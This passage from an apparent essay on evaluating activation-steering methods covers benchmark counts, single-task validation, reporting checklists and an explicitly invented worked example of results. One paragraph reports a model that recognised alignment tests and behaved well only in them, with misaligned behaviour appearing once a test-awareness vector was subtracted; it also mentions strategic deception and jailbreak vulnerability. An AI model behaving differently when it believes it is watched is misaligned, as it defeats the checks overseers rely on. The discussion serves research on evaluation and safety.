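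Some of the researchers who ran the 2024 experiments with Tan published broader advice that repeats these four properties. They also recommend common benchmarks with fixed test sets, tests in longer conversations and agentic tasks, and a deliberate search for cases where a method fails. They ask researchers to report any damage to the steered model, for example by running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring how well the model predicts high-quality text. Some loss on this last measure can be harmless. For example, a model steered away from toxic language should become worse at predicting toxic text.

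Da Silva and colleagues found that three methods often failed on new models, and they call for tests on a wide range of models and tasks. They also worry that researchers share much interpretability work through blog posts, with exciting results but little formal evaluation. *SteeringControl* (2025), the first version of the SteeringSafety benchmark, notes that even for a single behaviour such as refusal, researchers build their vectors from different data, formats and definitions, so a difference in results might not come from the methods.

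These researchers agree that success in a method's original set-up isn't enough, but they emphasize different things. Pres and colleagues want a realistic format, but they tested one model. Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models, but with multiple-choice questions and short answers such as a translated word. By either group's standards, the other's experiments leave an important gap. The researchers also differ on the minimum baseline. Pres and colleagues accept a comparison with the unsteered model, but AxBench and SteerScope show that a method can beat the unsteered model and still do worse than a prompt.

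### How many benchmarks are enough?

None of these recommendations specifies a number of benchmarks or models. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) sets one of the few explicit minimums in its proposed checklist for evaluating interpretability research. A new finding should hold for at least one example on a new model, and a new method should work for at least one example on a similar task. These requirements are very low, and DoLa would probably have met them even though it did little for most of the later models.

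The right number depends on how often the claim allows the method to fail. Suppose researchers draw benchmarks at random from the range that a claim covers, and steering helps on every one. With 95% confidence, the share of benchmarks on which it doesn't help could still be as high as these figures:

| Benchmarks tested, all with gains | Highest plausible share without a gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
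| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If steering failed on 53% of benchmarks, it would succeed on four in a row only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). By the same reasoning, five successes in a row are just enough to support "usually helps", while "almost always helps" takes dozens. These figures are optimistic because they ignore sampling error and assume that researchers choose benchmarks at random, which they rarely do.

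The same arithmetic applies to models, but a random sample is even harder to get. Trott points out that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers release them for particular commercial or research purposes. He also asks what is supposed to be the same in each model. Components in two models might have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. An experiment that searches all the layers can support only the claim that every model has a layer where steering works, which is much weaker than the claim that steering works a third of the way through every model.

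### The case for a single benchmark

One benchmark is enough to show that an effect exists. If a vector clearly raises a model's score and random vectors don't, steering can change that model's answers on that benchmark, even if the vector has no effect on others. One benchmark can also refute a universal claim, so a well-chosen counterexample may be more informative than several further successes.

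Some research is about one particular model. Trott considers the objection that interpretability should describe individual models, as a doctor describes a patient, and accepts that generality wouldn't matter in that case. He thinks the field mostly aims at general findings, but he quotes an earlier argument by Olah and colleagues that if different models shared few mechanisms, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society. A developer checking a model before release needs to know what happens in that model, and a result from 30 other models is only indirect evidence.

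*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues instead that one demanding practical task can tell us more than many easy benchmarks. It cites saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on. They looked convincing, but so did maps from a network with random weights. The paper proposes using interpretability to solve a problem, even a toy one, that other methods can't solve in a "fair fight" where every method gets the same resources. A false explanation of a network should be little help with such a task. If the task were to make a model more honest, the competing methods would include telling it to be honest, putting worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning it on the same data.

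Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team concludes that it learned far more from practical tasks than from measuring how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to transfer better to new data, but they mostly did not.

The same article describes a practical success with steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic couldn't have learned this from gains on a dozen trivia benchmarks. To show that steering revealed the behaviour rather than caused it, researchers also need to compare the result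 with the effects of unrelated vectors of the same length.

In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues make the related argument that the field should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research. By this standard, a method that reliably solves one important problem has succeeded, even if it fails everywhere else.

However, success on one hard task may still have the wrong explanation. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* gives an example from its author's own work. A method called SHIFT was used to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, after training on data in which the two were correlated. SHIFT found and removed parts of the model that seemed related to gender, but its author later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies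 before training a classifier worked about as well. SHIFT may do something more sophisticated, but showing this would require a task where deleting words fails. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Although the article argues for demanding tasks, it also recommends some breadth, in the form of testing on a different distribution of data.

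Broad tests also take a lot of resources. Yang and colleagues ran the less resource-intensive SteerScope benchmarks for all 500 concepts, but used only 50 concepts for four that needed more resources, including mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Using a tenth of the concepts makes the sampling error from differences between concepts about three times as large. They fully fine-tuned models for only 20 concepts and covered only two models. Da Silva and colleagues tested many more models but kept their function-vector test sets small, reasoning that they were looking for large differences.

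Testing on more benchmarks need not require more questions, because researchers can divide the same number among them. Suppose the true gain varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and steering changes 10% of answers. With 10,000 questions from one benchmark, the estimate of the average gain over all such benchmarks has a standard error of about 3.0 points. With 1,000 questions from each of ten benchmarks, the standard error is about 1.0 point. Using ten benchmarks still takes more work than using one, since each needs its own scoring code and checks.

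In Tan's experiments, vectors that worked on the original data tended to work on new data too, so testing in a few contexts may be enough to screen out bad vectors, which would also save money. This evidence comes from changing the instructions around the same questions. It doesn't cover a change from multiple choice to written answers, where ITI's results reversed.

These arguments support claims that an effect exists, that it occurs in one named model, or that a method is useful for one task. Results on a demanding task can also support the claim that a method beats prompting on that task, if the prompt was a strong baseline. None of these arguments justifies claiming that a method "improves truthfulness in language models" on the basis of one benchmark, but a paper that makes a narrower claim doesn't need to present its narrow evidence as a flaw.

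### What a good report contains

A paper that makes a general claim should include:

- The benchmarks, named before the final tests, with a reason for choosing each one and a statement of whether it should show a gain or no change.
- The data used to choose the layer, strength and other settings, which must be separate from the test questions.
- Every result, including losses and any benchmark that the researchers tried and dropped.
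- The gain on each benchmark with a 95% range, plus the variation when researchers refit the vector on different training examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. SteerScope includes a measure of this kind, which compares vectors fitted on different training subsets of the same size.
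- The spread over single inputs. For right-or-wrong scores, this means the number of answers that steering corrected and the number it made wrong. For steerability, it means the distribution of slopes and the share below zero.
- Results for the unsteered model, random vectors of the same length, and a prompt that someone has made a serious effort to write.
- Side effects, including behaviour under attack. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* describes methods that made models refuse fewer harmless requests without reducing general ability or refusal of harmful requests. Those checks would have suggested that the methods were safe, but steering also made the models much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.
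- The exact versions of the model and software. Da Silva and colleagues left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of their task-vector tests because changes between versions of Hugging Face's software got in the way.
- The scoring code, the judge's instructions and the model's full answers. The code would let readers find a problem like DoLa's missing softmax. The saved answers would let them use a new judge if a company withdraws the old one.

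Evaluators should also run a project's code and check whether the results match its report, as *The Story is Not the Science* recommends, because a well-written account can hide an experiment that doesn't work.

### One set of results, two summaries

Suppose researchers build a truthfulness vector for one chat model with 8 billion parameters. They use 417 TruthfulQA questions to fit the vector and choose its strength, and keep the other 400 for testing. They list all the tests in advance and compare steering with a one-sentence prompt. The two Natural Questions tests use the same 2,000 questions. These are their (invented) results:

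| Test | Questions | Score without and with steering | Corrected / made wrong | Gain from steering (95% range) | Gain from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 400 | 40.0% / 49.0% | 60 / 24 | +9.0 (4.6 to 13.4) | +7.0 |
| Natural Questions, multiple choice | 2,000 | 55.0% / 59.0% | 180 / 100 | +4.0 (2.4 to 5.6) | +3.5 |
| TriviaQA, multiple choice | 2,000 | 80.0% / 81.0% | 90 / 70 | +1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) | +1.5 |
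| Natural Questions, written | 2,000 | 30.0% / 26.0% | 110 / 190 | −4.0 (−5.7 to −2.3) | +0.5 |
| Arithmetic, written | 1,000 | 70.0% / 67.0% | 20 / 50 | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.4) | −0.5 |

An overstated summary could use only correct numbers:

> Our truth vector improves truthfulness by an average of 4.7 points across three benchmarks, showing that it captures a general representation of truth.

The average includes the source benchmark, and without that benchmark the gain is 2.5 points. The TriviaQA result could be noise. The summary leaves out the losses and the prompt, which did nearly as well as the vector or better on every multiple-choice test. The table doesn't show what the vector represents.

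An accurate summary would be longer:

> On one 8-billion-parameter chat model, a vector fitted on TruthfulQA raised multiple-choice accuracy by 9.0 points on TruthfulQA questions not used for fitting and by 4.0 points on Natural Questions. The 1.0-point gain on TriviaQA was within the margin of error. When the model wrote its own answers to the same Natural Questions items, steering lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. It also lowered arithmetic accuracy by 3.0 points. A one-sentence prompt produced similar multiple-choice gains without a clear loss on either written test. We did not test other models.

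The results refute the claim that this vector works across formats on this model, because it raised scores in one format and lowered them in the other on the same questions. They support transfer to one new multiple-choice dataset. A larger TriviaQA test could show whether the vector also transfers there. With 8,000 questions and the same rates of change, the range for the gain would be about 0.4 to 1.6 points, which would establish a small gain.
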